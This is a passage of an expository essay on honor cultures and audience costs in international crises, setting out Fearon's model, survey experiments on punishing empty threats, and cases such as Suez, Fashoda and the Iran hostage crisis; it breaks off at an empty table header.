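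As evidence for the role of herding, Nisbett and Cohen reported that, within the South, white men killed far more often in the hills and dry plains, which suit grazing, than in the wetter lowlands, which suit crops. In 2000 the criminologists Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin reexamined these figures and found no reliable link between herding and homicide once they allowed for white poverty. Poor land could both lead people to herd and make them poor, so it is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing counties.

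In a 2014 article, the economist Pauline Grosjean used the 1790 census to show that counties with more Scots-Irish settlers at that time have more homicides today, especially by white offenders, but only in the South. Grosjean attributes this regional difference to the weakness of early Southern institutions, which fits the part of Nisbett and Cohen's theory about policing.

Yiming Cao and colleagues tested the herding idea worldwide in 2021. They found that the folklore of traditional herding societies emphasizes violence, punishment and revenge more. Ethnic groups whose ancestors relied more on herding have more frequent and severe conflicts today, and in a global survey their members say they are more willing to take revenge. This is the best evidence for a connection with herding, because the pattern appears in many places with different histories. It is still a correlation, and herders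 also tend to live on dry land, where people have other reasons to fight over water and pasture.

### Whether honor deters attack

These studies found that herding is associated with a readiness for revenge, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that a herder who avenges every slight will lose fewer animals to thieves, but none of the studies measured that. Raids on the Anglo-Scottish border continued for centuries although the families there were notorious for feuding. The raids might have been worse without the feuds, or the feuds might have led to more raids.

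Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, describe a similar conflict in research on individuals. People in honor cultures and poorly policed neighborhoods often say that showing toughness protects them, and several laboratory experiments support this. But surveys and crime records show that aggressive people are victims of violence more often than others. This may be partly because people become aggressive in places that are already dangerous.

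Benard and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on how easily the other side can arm itself. They cite a dispute in 1850s Corsica in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then a knife, and lost both. He then borrowed a rifle, came back and shot the larger man dead. The larger man's size had protected him only until his opponent found a better weapon.

They tested this with students who believed they were competing with each other for 50 points, though a computer simulated their partners. If one player challenged and the other deferred, the challenger took all 50. If both deferred, each got 15, and if both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100. Between players of equal strength, deferring is the better choice only if the partner is more than 58% likely to challenge. Players could also pay to become stronger, at a price that the experimenters varied.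 Aggression had the expected deterrent effect when strength was expensive and when it was cheap, but not at a price in between. The price of strength seems to matter, but in a less orderly way than the theory suggests.

An honor norm makes the response to an insult predictable, which deters opponents who would lose from a fight but can attract attacks from those who would gain from one. In 1870 Bismarck edited a report of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war. Dafoe and colleagues mention that some terrorist groups may attack to provoke a costly retaliation.

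### Whether attacks raise resolve

Honor can deter attacks only if being attacked makes the target more willing to fight. The usual theory of coercion instead assumes that people who suffer or expect harm become more willing to give in. Dafoe and colleagues tested the two ideas in February 2016 with 1,761 Americans recruited online. Everyone read about a tense dispute over US military access to the East China Sea. Some read nothing more, while others also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed its pilot.

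| Willing to accept, in order to assert US claims | No incident | Plane shot down |
|---|---|---|
| The use of military force | 40% | 64% |
| At least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Some US military deaths | 27% | 38% |

The death of one pilot raised support for using force from a minority to a clear majority. This effect was six to ten times as large as the effect of telling people the United States had the stronger forces in the region.

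An attack also shows what kind of opponent China is, which could be a good reason to resist unrelated to honor. To account for this, another group read that a Chinese plane had made several dangerously close passes at an American plane and hit it on the third, killing the pilot. A comparison group read about the same maneuvers ending in a near miss. The outcomes differed only by luck, and both groups judged China's intentions and strength similarly. Support for using force was 58% after the collision and 46% after the near miss. But readers of the collision story expected more American deaths in the future, so the design may not have removed every difference in what the two groups inferred.

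A last group read that the pilot had died in a storm on a routine flight, and they were no more resolved than people who read of no incident, so respondents were not just trying to justify a loss the country had already suffered. Dafoe and colleagues also asked respondents for their reasons. The attack and the collision mainly increased the importance they placed on punishing China and on honoring the pilot "so that his death will not have been in vain", and had a weaker effect on their concern for America's reputation. These reasons look more like honor or vengeance than a plan to deter the next attack, and they may help explain why voters penalize leaders who back down.

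The experiment tested harm, not spoken threats. For evidence on threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on historical cases such as the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, when French agents demanded bribes from American envoys and the public answered with the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". Such cases are memorable because the demand backfired. Many of the targets in Sechser's records complied, so a demand does not always stiffen resistance.

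### Whether honor wins disputes

A leader who cares more about honor should be slower to give way once a dispute has begun. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey 2016) tests for this effect in American foreign policy by comparing presidents who grew up in the South, about a third of the total, with the rest. It treats a president's region of origin as close to random with respect to the disputes he faces. Compared with conflicts under other presidents, those under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

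One would expect that pattern if Southern presidents were more determined to stand firm and their opponents eventually noticed. Other features of Southern presidencies didn't seem to explain it, and it held up in comparisons of otherwise similar presidents. But there have been few Southern presidents, and voters may elect a different kind of person from the South than from the North. The comparison also leaves out any opponents whom a president's firmness deterred.

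Winning more often is worthwhile only if the extra victories outweigh the extra fighting. Suppose a Southern president wins 30% of disputes instead of 10% and uses force in 60% instead of 30%. These figures are invented but have the same ratios. His firmness is worthwhile if a victory is worth more than one and a half times the losses from using force, and because his disputes also last longer, a victory must be worth even more than that.

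These results might reflect concern for reputation in general rather than honor. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, also compared the same leaders at different times in office. New leaders have a shorter record and more years to benefit from a good one, so they should care more about looking resolute, and their behavior in conflicts fitted that prediction. A leader's upbringing doesn't change during their time in office, so ordinary concern for reputation can produce similar behavior without a culture of honor.

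### What honor costs in violence

Two people bound by honor can't back down from each other, and they meet more often as the norm spreads. If one person in five is bound to answer every challenge, 4% of random encounters bring two such people together, compared with 64% if four in five are bound. The southern students' behavior suggests that politeness keeps many of these encounters from becoming disputes, but a careless remark can still lead to a killing. The high rate of deadly arguments in the South is the clearest sign of this danger.

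Honor norms also make errors dangerous. The American public was outraged when the battleship USS *Maine* sank in Havana harbor in 1898, although nobody knew whether Spain was responsible. The United States went to war within months. Governments have exploited this readiness to retaliate by staging attacks on themselves. In November 1939, the Soviet Union shelled its own village of Mainila and blamed Finland, days before invading.

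### When the norm outlives its use

The students at Michigan had no herds to protect and could have called the police. A norm can persist even then, because anyone who drops it alone is still penalized. Hamilton could see that dueling was wrong and wasteful, and he was probably right that declining would have damaged him. His refusal to back down may have been a sensible response to the norm, even if everyone would have been better off without the norm.

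People may also keep up a norm that few of them support. In 2008 the psychologists Joseph Vandello, Dov Cohen and Sean Ransom reported that southern white men were more likely than northern ones to overestimate how aggressive their peers were. A man who thinks others expect him to fight has a reason to fight, and people who see him fight become surer that others expect it.

The conditions that made honor norms useful still exist in some places. In neighborhoods where people don't trust the police, a man who ignores a robbery may well invite another. Countries have no police to call either, so a norm that does only harm in a Tennessee bar might still be of some use to a president from that state in a dispute with another country.

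Where courts work, reformers can try to change how people judge someone who concedes. In 1844, after one officer had killed another in a duel, the British army revised its Articles of War to declare it "suitable to the character of honourable men to apologise" for a wrong or insult, and equally honorable for the injured man to accept. An officer could now decline to fight without admitting to cowardice, and dueling in the army soon died out.

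## How audience costs are supposed to work

An officer who ignored an insult lost standing among his fellow officers whether or not he had promised to fight. A political leader can deliberately expose himself to a similar penalty by publicly threatening another country. If he then backs down, voters may punish him for the empty threat as well as for what he gave away. The extra punishment is called the audience cost, and it gives him a reason to fight that he didn't have before he made the threat.

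### Fearon's model

The standard account comes from Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. Two states want a prize that only one of them can have, and at every moment each leader can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. The argument has four steps:

1. A leader who backs down after a public threat loses the prize and also pays an audience cost.
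2. The audience cost grows as the public confrontation goes on.
3. Past some point, fighting is better for the leader than backing down.
4. The other side can see this, so it expects a leader who has reached that point to fight.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each side has an even chance of winning a war but would suffer losses worth 60 by fighting it. Fighting is then worth 50 − 60 = −10. A leader who has made no threat gets 0 by giving up the prize, so he would give way. After a threat that carries an audience cost of 15, giving way is worth −15, so he would rather fight. An opponent that has made no threat still gets 0 by giving way and −10 by fighting, so it gives way. The leader wins the prize without incurring the audience cost, because he never backs down.

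To see why growth matters, suppose this leader's audience cost starts at zero and rises by 5 a week, while the opponent's rises by 1. After two weeks he will prefer war to backing down, and the opponent will do so after ten. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, shows that if both sides know all this, the opponent gives up immediately. It would have to concede after two weeks anyway, and waiting would only add to its own audience cost.

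Leaders in Fearon's model don't know how much the other side would lose in a war. Those with the most to lose back down during the crisis, so the longer a leader holds out, the more likely it is that he would fight. Eventually, none of the leaders who remain will back down. Fearon finds that once a crisis has begun, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Visible differences in military strength, or in how much each side cares about the prize, have no direct effect on who backs down.

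### Revealing resolve and creating it

A public threat can do two different things, depending on how the leader felt about war beforehand. Here are three leaders who each make a threat with an audience cost of 15:

| Cost of war to the leader | Value of fighting | Response to resistance without a threat | Response to resistance after a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | Fights | Fights |
| 60 | −10 | Gives way | Fights |
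| 90 | −40 | Gives way | Gives way and pays 15 |

The leader with a war cost of 45 was willing to fight all along, so the threat's only effect is to help him convince the opponent. The leader with a war cost of 60 was not willing to fight until he made the threat. The opponent has equal reason to fear both, but the second leader would still give in if someone removed the penalty for doing so.

The leader with a war cost of 90 is bluffing. He gains 100 if the opponent gives way and loses 15 if it doesn't, so the bluff is worth trying if its chance of success is above 13%. An audience cost of 15 therefore does little to deter bluffing for a prize of 100. If the audience cost were 50, he would rather fight than back down, and his threat would no longer be a bluff.

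A leader can create resolve even when neither side is uncertain about the other. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* models two sides who know everything about each other, so a threat reveals nothing new, and finds that public commitments still give a leader bargaining leverage.

### When both sides are locked in

If both leaders have made threats that carry an audience cost of 15, each gets −15 by giving way and −10 by fighting, so they go to war. Before the threats, each would have given way, because doing so would have left them with 0.

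Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls this "war with regret" and argues that the original threat may still have been a reasonable gamble. Suppose the leader thinks the opponent has a two-in-three chance of giving way. His threat is worth about 63 on average, even though it leads to war one time in three. With these numbers, a threat is worth making if the opponent has more than a 9% chance of giving way. If the leader knows the opponent would fight, he makes no threat, because it would force him into a war he doesn't want.

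Locked-in leaders could still compromise if the prize can be divided. An even split would give each of them 50, or 35 after the audience cost, compared with −10 from war. They would prefer war to an even split only if the audience cost of compromising were more than 60. So this kind of war is more likely over a throne than over money, unless the audiences are very unforgiving.

### Whether a stricter audience always helps

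In Fearon's model, leaders benefit from being able to generate large audience costs. Özyurt changes one assumption by adding a chance that either leader is committed never to back down, whatever the cost of war. A leader who holds out can then build a reputation for commitment, as in Abreu and Gul's work on bargaining. An audience cost that rises over time works like impatience in this setting, because the faster one leader's cost rises, the sooner an opponent who holds out builds that reputation.

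Suppose the two sides differ only in how fast their audience costs rise. The faster rise helps a leader if

(value of the prize) / (net loss from war) > (chance of being committed) / (chance of not being committed).

In the example, the prize is worth 100 and the net loss from war is 10, so the faster rise helps unless each side is more than 91% likely to be committed. If war cost each side 150 instead of 60, the net loss would be 100 and the limit would drop to 50%. A strict audience is therefore more likely to hurt when war would be terrible. Özyurt adds that only a rapid rise in audience cost can hurt, and that a cost that is high from the start always helps.

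### Losing the issue and breaking a threat

Voters may punish a leader for losing a disputed island even if he never threatened anyone over it. If that punishment lowers his payoff by 8, giving way is worth −8 to him without a threat and −23 after one. The audience cost is still 15, because it includes only the extra punishment the threat adds.

The 8 makes the leader more willing to fight, but he can't raise it by making a threat. If it were 12, he would fight for the island even without making a threat. An observer who saw him make a public threat and then refuse to back down might wrongly conclude that the threat caused his refusal.

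It is less obvious why voters would add the other 15. If war is worse for them than losing the island, they should be glad their leader backed down. Fearon suggests that domestic opponents punish a retreat for damaging the country's credibility or honor. Others suggest that voters see an empty threat as a sign of incompetence.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, points out that the model assumes these costs without explaining them. It is hard to show why they would arise if voters, rival politicians and leaders all pursue their own interests, but if they arise for any reason, Fearon's conclusions follow from his other assumptions. Slantchev also doubts that they are often large enough to make war the better choice. In the example, they only have to exceed 10. If war cost 500, fighting would be worth −450, so the audience cost would have to exceed 450, more than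 four times the value of the prize.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two ways for a leader to show that he means what he says. He can tie his hands by creating audience costs, which he suffers only if he backs down. Or he can sink costs by spending money he won't get back whatever happens, for instance on moving troops.

Sinking costs doesn't change what the leader wants to do next. If he spends 15 before the opponent responds, giving way is worth −15 and fighting is worth −25, so he still gives way. Spending can only show that he was already willing to fight, and it shows this best if an unresolved leader would lose more by taking the same step.

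In Slantchev's lecture example, winning the crisis is worth 10, and it costs a resolved state 5 to escalate and an unresolved state 11. The unresolved state would lose by escalating even if the opponent gave way at once, so it doesn't escalate, and the opponent can trust escalation as a sign of resolve.

If escalating costs the unresolved state only 7, it may still bluff. But a successful bluff now earns it only 3, so the opponent can limit bluffing by resisting 15% of the time, compared with 50% when escalation is free. The risk of war falls by more than two-thirds.

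Tying hands leaves the leader better off when it works, since the leader loses nothing if the opponent gives way. But it also carries more risk of war, because it makes some leaders fight when they would otherwise have conceded.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that preparing an army does both at once. Suppose mobilization costs the leader 15 and raises his chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Fighting is now worth 70 − 60 − 15 = −5 to him and giving way is worth −15, so he would fight. The opponent's chance of winning drops to 30%, so fighting is worth 30 − 60 = −30 to it. Even an opponent that would face an audience cost of 15 for giving way would now rather give way. A speech can't weaken the other side's commitment like this. In Fearon's 1997 models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but Slantchev finds that they sometimes bluff by mobilizing.

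The political scientist Reiter lists other means of tying hands besides audiences, including binding alliance treaties and giving mad leaders or computers the ability to start a war.

### Who can hold an autocrat to a threat

Fearon suggested that democracies generate larger audience costs because voters can remove a leader at the next election. He called this a "plausible working hypothesis", and the model itself does not depend on the type of government.

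An autocrat also needs supporters, such as generals and the heads of the secret police. They may be less likely than voters to turn on him, but the penalty is harsher, because autocrats who lose office often lose their lives too. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that such elites can hold an autocrat to his threats if they have a reason to punish him and can act together, and if foreign governments can see that they might. A ruling committee that can vote its leader out could meet these conditions, while a dictator whose police watch every general probably faces little threat of punishment. Foreign governments may find it hard to tell these two kinds of regime apart.

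Jessica Chen Weiss has described how the Chinese government can use nationalist protests in the same way. Crowds denouncing a foreign country may turn on their own government if it gives in to that country, and a large protest is harder to stop than a small one. If the government lets a protest grow when it could easily have broken it up, foreign diplomats can infer that it has accepted this risk. Stopping the protest early suggests that the government wants room to compromise.

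### Why leaders may keep quiet

Public commitments can hurt both sides even when they don't lead to war. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed in a 2005 bargaining model that these commitments can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by making a high public demand whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made one.

Suppose two negotiators are dividing 100. If neither makes a public promise, they split it evenly. If only one publicly promises to get at least 70, the other accepts 30. If both promise to get at least 70, they still split it evenly, and each loses 10 in audience costs for breaking the promise.

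| | Second keeps quiet | Second promises 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps quiet** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **First promises 70** | 70, 30 | 40, 40 |

Each negotiator prefers 70 to 50 and 40 to 30, so both make the promise and end up with 40 each. If the audience cost were above 20, a negotiator would do better to keep quiet once the other had made the promise. The game would then be chicken, and each side would have a reason to promise first.

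A public threat can also make it harder for the target to give way. Voters in the target country may punish their own leader for submitting to a foreigner, and Slantchev warns that two leaders who would both privately prefer to concede can trap each other in this way. If the target's leader gets −15 by giving way in public and −10 by fighting, he fights.

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both sides have an audience, and finds that private threats can work even though they are less credible than public ones. The target's leader can give way to a private threat without his voters finding out, so giving way is worth 0 to him again. But if he resists and the threat is a bluff, he gets the prize, so with the numbers used here he gives way only if he is at least 91% sure the other side would fight. Private threats therefore suit leaders whom the other side already believes.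 A leader with less credibility may have to threaten publicly and risk making his opponent unwilling to give way.

Leaders who do speak in public often make threats vague enough to deny later. This lowers the audience cost of backing down, but it also weakens the commitment. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that leaders generally prefer to keep their freedom of action. Slantchev replies that they would not need to avoid clear public threats unless breaking one would hurt them.

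### A union leader's promise

The same mechanism works in wage talks. Suppose a strike would end in a 3% raise on average, but would cost the union's members the equivalent of two percentage points of pay and the employer the equivalent of three. To avoid a strike, the union leader should accept any raise above 1%, and the employer should be willing to pay up to 6%.

Before the talks, the leader promises the members a raise of at least 5%. If he settles for less, he will probably lose the next union election, which is as bad for him as losing four percentage points of the raise. A 4% settlement is now worth nothing to him, while a strike is still worth 1%. The promise has raised the minimum he will accept from 1% to 5%, and the employer pays 5% because that is still cheaper than a strike.

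This works only if the members forgive a leader who strikes and loses. If they would also vote him out for coming back from a strike with 3%, he gains nothing by striking rather than settling for 4%. Fearon's model makes the same assumption about war, where only a leader who backs down incurs the audience cost.

Now suppose the employer's chief executive has promised shareholders to pay no more than 4%, and that breaking the promise would hurt as much as paying another two points. A 5% raise would then be as bad for the employer as a 7% raise, which is worse than the 6% a strike would cost. The union strikes, although before the promises both sides would have preferred any raise between 1% and 6% to a strike. They may still avoid the strike if they find terms that let both claim to have kept their word, such as a 4% raise with a one-time bonus worth another 1%.

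## What the evidence on audience costs shows

The union leader's promise wins his members 5% only if they would punish him for breaking it, he expects them to, the employer knows this, and the employer pays more because of it. A president who publicly threatens another country relies on the same four conditions. Most of the evidence on whether voters punish empty threats comes from survey experiments. The evidence on the other three conditions comes mainly from historical crises and is weaker.

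### Whether voters punish empty threats

In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published a survey experiment that many later researchers have copied. American respondents read about a country that invades its neighbor. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to push the invaders out by force, the invasion continues, and the president sends no troops. The United States stays out of the war either way, so any difference in approval must come from the threat. Backing down from a verbal threat lowered the president's approval by 16 points, and backing down after a show of force lowered it more. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% cited the gap between the president's words and actions.

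If voters dislike broken promises in general, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, using 2,226 Americans recruited online in the summer of 2014. About 370 people read each of six versions of Tomz's story, in which events unfolded differently.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
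|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force | Did not use it | 29% |
| Threatened force | Did not use it, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force | Used it | 53% |
| "We will stay out" | Used force | 41% |
| "We will stay out" | Used force, citing new information | 51% |

A president who threatened force and then backed down was rated 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along. A president who went to war after saying he would stay out was rated 12 points lower than one who threatened force and then used it.

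In the same figures, if the president had promised to stay out, using force was 10 points less popular than not using it, but if he had made a threat, it was 24 points more popular. Fearon's model depends on this kind of reversal, in which a leader who would have given way does better by fighting once he has made a threat. But the story didn't mention casualties or who won, and a war with heavy casualties might have been less popular than a broken threat.

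*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found that people punish a president who backs out of a threat, which is the result that matters most for commitment. But they no longer punished a president who backed into a war. Either voters care less about consistency than the first study suggested, or how much they care depends on the time and setting.

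A survey also shows respondents the broken threat directly. In real life, voters hear about a crisis over weeks, alongside news about prices and scandals, and may hardly notice that the president backed down from a threat.

### What the penalty is for

When a president threatens force and then backs down, some voters may dislike the threat more than the broken word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate the two reactions. They found that people punish leaders both for threatening force in the first place (a "belligerence cost") and for being inconsistent. They conclude that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

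A leader incurs a belligerence cost, the penalty for making any threat at all, whether or not he carries out the threat, so it gives him no extra reason to carry it out. Suppose fighting is worth −10 to a leader and giving way is worth 0, but voters would impose a penalty of 15 if he made a threat and then backed down. If the whole 15 is for breaking his word, he prefers to fight. If 9 of it is for making the threat, fighting is worth −19 and backing down is worth −15, so he backs down. An experiment that compared only staying out with backing down would find a penalty of 15 in both cases.

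In Levy and colleagues' data, 53% approved of a president who threatened force and used it, and 51% approved of one who stayed out. This suggests that the threat itself did little to lower approval on average, though that average could include both hawks who liked the war and doves who disliked the threat. Kertzer and Brutger found that the reaction varies considerably with a leader's constituency, so the same speech could commit one president more firmly than another.

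Voters might also see a retreat as a sign of incompetence. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, describes experiments run with Nicholas Sambanis in which apparent incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. When respondents read that Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed, they thought less of a president who stayed out, so backing down looked less bad by comparison.

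Nomikos and Sambanis also gave some of their American respondents a story about a foreign leader, whose broken threats couldn't harm the reputation of the United States. Respondents still disapproved when this leader backed down. They may simply dislike politicians who say one thing and do another, at least when a survey describes one.

Levy and colleagues came to a different view of the motive. Their respondents worried mainly that other countries would stop believing American threats and promises, and judgments of the president's competence explained less.

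A leader who expects voters to punish him for backing down has a reason to carry out his threat, whatever their motive. But if they mainly judge competence, the penalty should be largest when they expect a war to go well. His threat would then bind him most in the wars he has least reason to avoid, and do little to make him fight one that voters expect to go badly.

### How leaders excuse a retreat

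In Levy and colleagues' experiment, approval was highest, at 65%, for a president who threatened force and then backed down, explaining that new information showed the war was not in America's interest. Respondents also read that military experts agreed. Approval was 14 points lower for a president who stayed out from the start. An earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found a smaller difference in the same direction, 39% against 33%, but it was not statistically significant.

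An excuse this good removes the commitment. Carrying out the threat without the new information was 24 points more popular than backing down without it, but 12 points less popular than backing down with it. In a follow-up survey by Levy and colleagues, new intelligence and the experts' agreement each reduced the penalty for backing down, even without the other.

Real presidents can't count on so much help. The respondents had no reason to doubt that the information existed or that the experts agreed, but a rival party would probably dispute both.

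Still, leaders have plenty of excuses for backing down. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, list several that governments have used or could use. A leader can argue that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did, that a minor gesture such as boycotting the Olympics has already carried it out, or that the opponent has given something in return. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending MiG fighters there.

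### Whether leaders tie their own hands

Snyder and Borghard searched the crises since 1945 for a public that opposed using force, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear case, and they give four reasons why audience costs rarely matter:

1. Leaders avoid threats that would commit them, because they want to keep their options open.
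2. Voters care more about the results of a policy than about whether the leader kept his word.
3. Voters care about their country's honor whether or not the leader has threatened anyone.
4. Authoritarian governments don't think about a democratic leader's voters in the way the theory requires.

For the first, they rely partly on a 1977 book by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on twentieth-century crises, which found no case in which a threat committed a leader who wasn't already committed. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had nearly always already decided to fight. Others warned of "grave consequences" without saying what they would be.

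The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a series of great-power crises. In 1878, for example, Britain publicly opposed Russia's gains from a war with the Ottoman Empire. In Trachtenberg's view, the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, wanted to make clear that Britain would go to war unless Russia moderated its demands, and wasn't trying to limit his own freedom of action.

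Slantchev takes leaders' caution as a sign that breaking a threat would harm them, but he adds that leaders can't always avoid committing themselves. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence to show an angry public that he wasn't giving way, and after that he couldn't make even minor concessions. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling in a dispute with France over Morocco. The German government then accepted a settlement that looked humiliating, which did it serious political damage. Slantchev uses both episodes, which Trachtenberg himself describes, to show that public opinion can constrain leaders. But he doesn't think Fashoda supports Fearon's original model, because British military moves,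 not the published correspondence, made France give way.

Snyder and Borghard read Fashoda differently. The British public was furious about the French advance before Salisbury published anything, and hardliners in his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm. Public opinion constrained Salisbury in both accounts, but they differ on how much his own public stand added to that constraint.

Slantchev's point about avoidance is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because leaders may keep a threat vague for reasons other than fear of their voters. They may worry about provoking the other side or alarming their allies, or they may not want to commit to a war they think would be a mistake.

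The best evidence that a leader worried about his own words comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, after learning that it had, he told advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care, because doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. A week later he agreed with his brother Robert that he would have been impeached if he had not acted.

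But about 70% of Americans already wanted tougher measures against Cuba before they learned of the missiles. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later said that domestic politics had been the reason for the September warning. Public pressure had produced the threat, and voters might have punished Kennedy for inaction even if he had never made it. It's also unclear whether the risks he mentioned on 16 October came from American voters or from Soviet leaders who would think him weak. Snyder and Borghard accept that audience costs played some part, but only because the public was already hawkish.

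### The Suez ultimatum

The clearest broken ultimatum in their survey comes from the Suez crisis. In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal, which a British and French company had run. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, which it did on 29 October. Britain and France then gave Israel and Egypt twelve hours to pull back ten miles from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to use whatever force was necessary if either side refused.

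Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed its airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. The pound was already weak, and the United States then threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars and credit. Britain accepted a cease-fire on 6 November, France had to follow, and both soon withdrew.

If voters punish empty threats, Anthony Eden's government should have suffered. In Gallup's polls, more of the British public opposed using force than supported it, both before and during the Suez operation.

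| When Gallup asked | Question | For force | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | What to do if talks failed (military action, or economic and political action) | 33% | 47% |
| September | Whether to threaten to send troops to the canal | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Whether military action was right | 37% | 44% |
| December | Whether military action had been right | 49% | 36% |
| December | Whether to have continued fighting or accepted the cease-fire | 34% | 53% |

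A few days after the cease-fire, 53% agreed with the way Eden had handled the crisis. The Labour opposition attacked him for using force, not for stopping. Fifteen hawkish members of his own party abstained in a confidence vote, which he won easily. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, where most people had also preferred other measures, Prime Minister Guy Mollet's approval rose from 29% in July to 39% the following March.

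The crisis strongly supports Snyder and Borghard's second objection, since people who had never wanted the war were glad when it ended. It is a less convincing test of whether a threat can bind a leader. Eden and Mollet had agreed on the invasion before they issued the ultimatum, so they weren't using it to bind themselves. American pressure also gave Eden a reason to stop, much as new information did for the president in the surveys. Some Conservatives may have gently pushed Eden to resign, which would be a penalty from his party that opinion polls couldn't measure.

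One could object that Britain carried out its threat, at least in part. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the halfhearted operation had done what the ultimatum promised.

### National honor as a rival explanation

President Jimmy Carter did suffer for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979 when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. At first, 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By early April 1980, 51% approved of a military strike if Iran did so, and 71% agreed that the crisis had made the United States look "weak and helpless".

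On 17 April, Carter said that if sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A rescue mission failed a week later, and he took no further military action. In June, 74% rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the election to Ronald Reagan.

The timing suggests that this was not an audience cost, because the public had turned hawkish and begun to feel humiliated before Carter made his clearest threat. The seizure of the embassy was an insult regardless of what he said, and the experiment with the downed American pilot showed that attacks can make people more willing to fight. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions toward Iran had fallen short of his threats. But no pollster asked about exactly that, so some voters may have felt this way without leaving a record. The economy was also hurting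 Carter, and only 8% of voters said the hostages were the main influence on their choice.

Both explanations predict that a leader will find it hard to back down, but the pressure from wounded honor exists before he makes a threat. Opinion polls from before and after the threat could distinguish the two explanations, but leaders often make threats because opinion has already hardened, as Kennedy and Carter did.

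Concern for honor has limits too. In a December 1980 poll, 52% said the hostages' lives were more important than the nation's honor.

### Why large audience costs would be hard to see

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz has pointed out a basic problem with looking for leaders whom voters have punished. If audience costs are large, leaders will take care not to incur them, so nobody will observe the largest penalties.

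Suppose 100 leaders make threats and all meet resistance. Half would lose 5 by backing down, and the other half would lose 50. Each would lose 10 by fighting, so the first group backs down and the second fights. A historian who studied the leaders who backed down would find an average penalty of 5, although the average across all 100 is 27.5. In practice the gap could be wider, because leaders facing a penalty of 50 would make fewer threats they didn't want to carry out, and some of their opponents would give in.

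Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco report in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) that researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science because of this problem. The same problem makes Suez weaker evidence against the theory. Eden may have felt free to stop because he knew his voters wouldn't mind. If so, we can learn little from his experience about a leader whose voters would.

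Snyder and Borghard think the selection argument goes too far. A threat binds a leader only if he risks punishment for breaking it, and leaders who take risks sometimes lose, so at least a few should have made a clear threat, broken it and been punished. They also studied crises in which no leader incurred audience costs, looking for traces of them such as leaders discussing their opponent's voters, and found few.

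Another way around the problem is to infer audience costs from how countries behave in disputes. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco built a model in which two countries repeatedly choose whether to start a dispute, stand firm or back down, and estimated the audience cost that best explains each country's record. They found that a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it can expect to stand firm and make its opponent back down. They nevertheless calculate that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful. But this method assumes that leaders and their opponents understand audience costs and act on them, so it can't be independent evidence that they do.

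### Whether adversaries notice

An audience cost can't win a concession from an adversary who doesn't know about it, though it can still start a war. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked whether people in the threatened country understand the pressure on the leader threatening them.

In October 2025, the researchers recruited 1,404 Americans online to read about Country A, which wants the United States to leave a military base in a neighboring rival. In half the stories, the leader of Country A threatens to remove the base by force, then does nothing when the United States refuses to leave. In the other half, he makes no threat and does nothing. The researchers randomly described Country A as a democracy or a dictatorship, and also varied its military strength, motives, interests and location. They asked respondents whether the people of Country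 A would approve of how their leader handled the situation.

| | Country A is a democracy | Country A is a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
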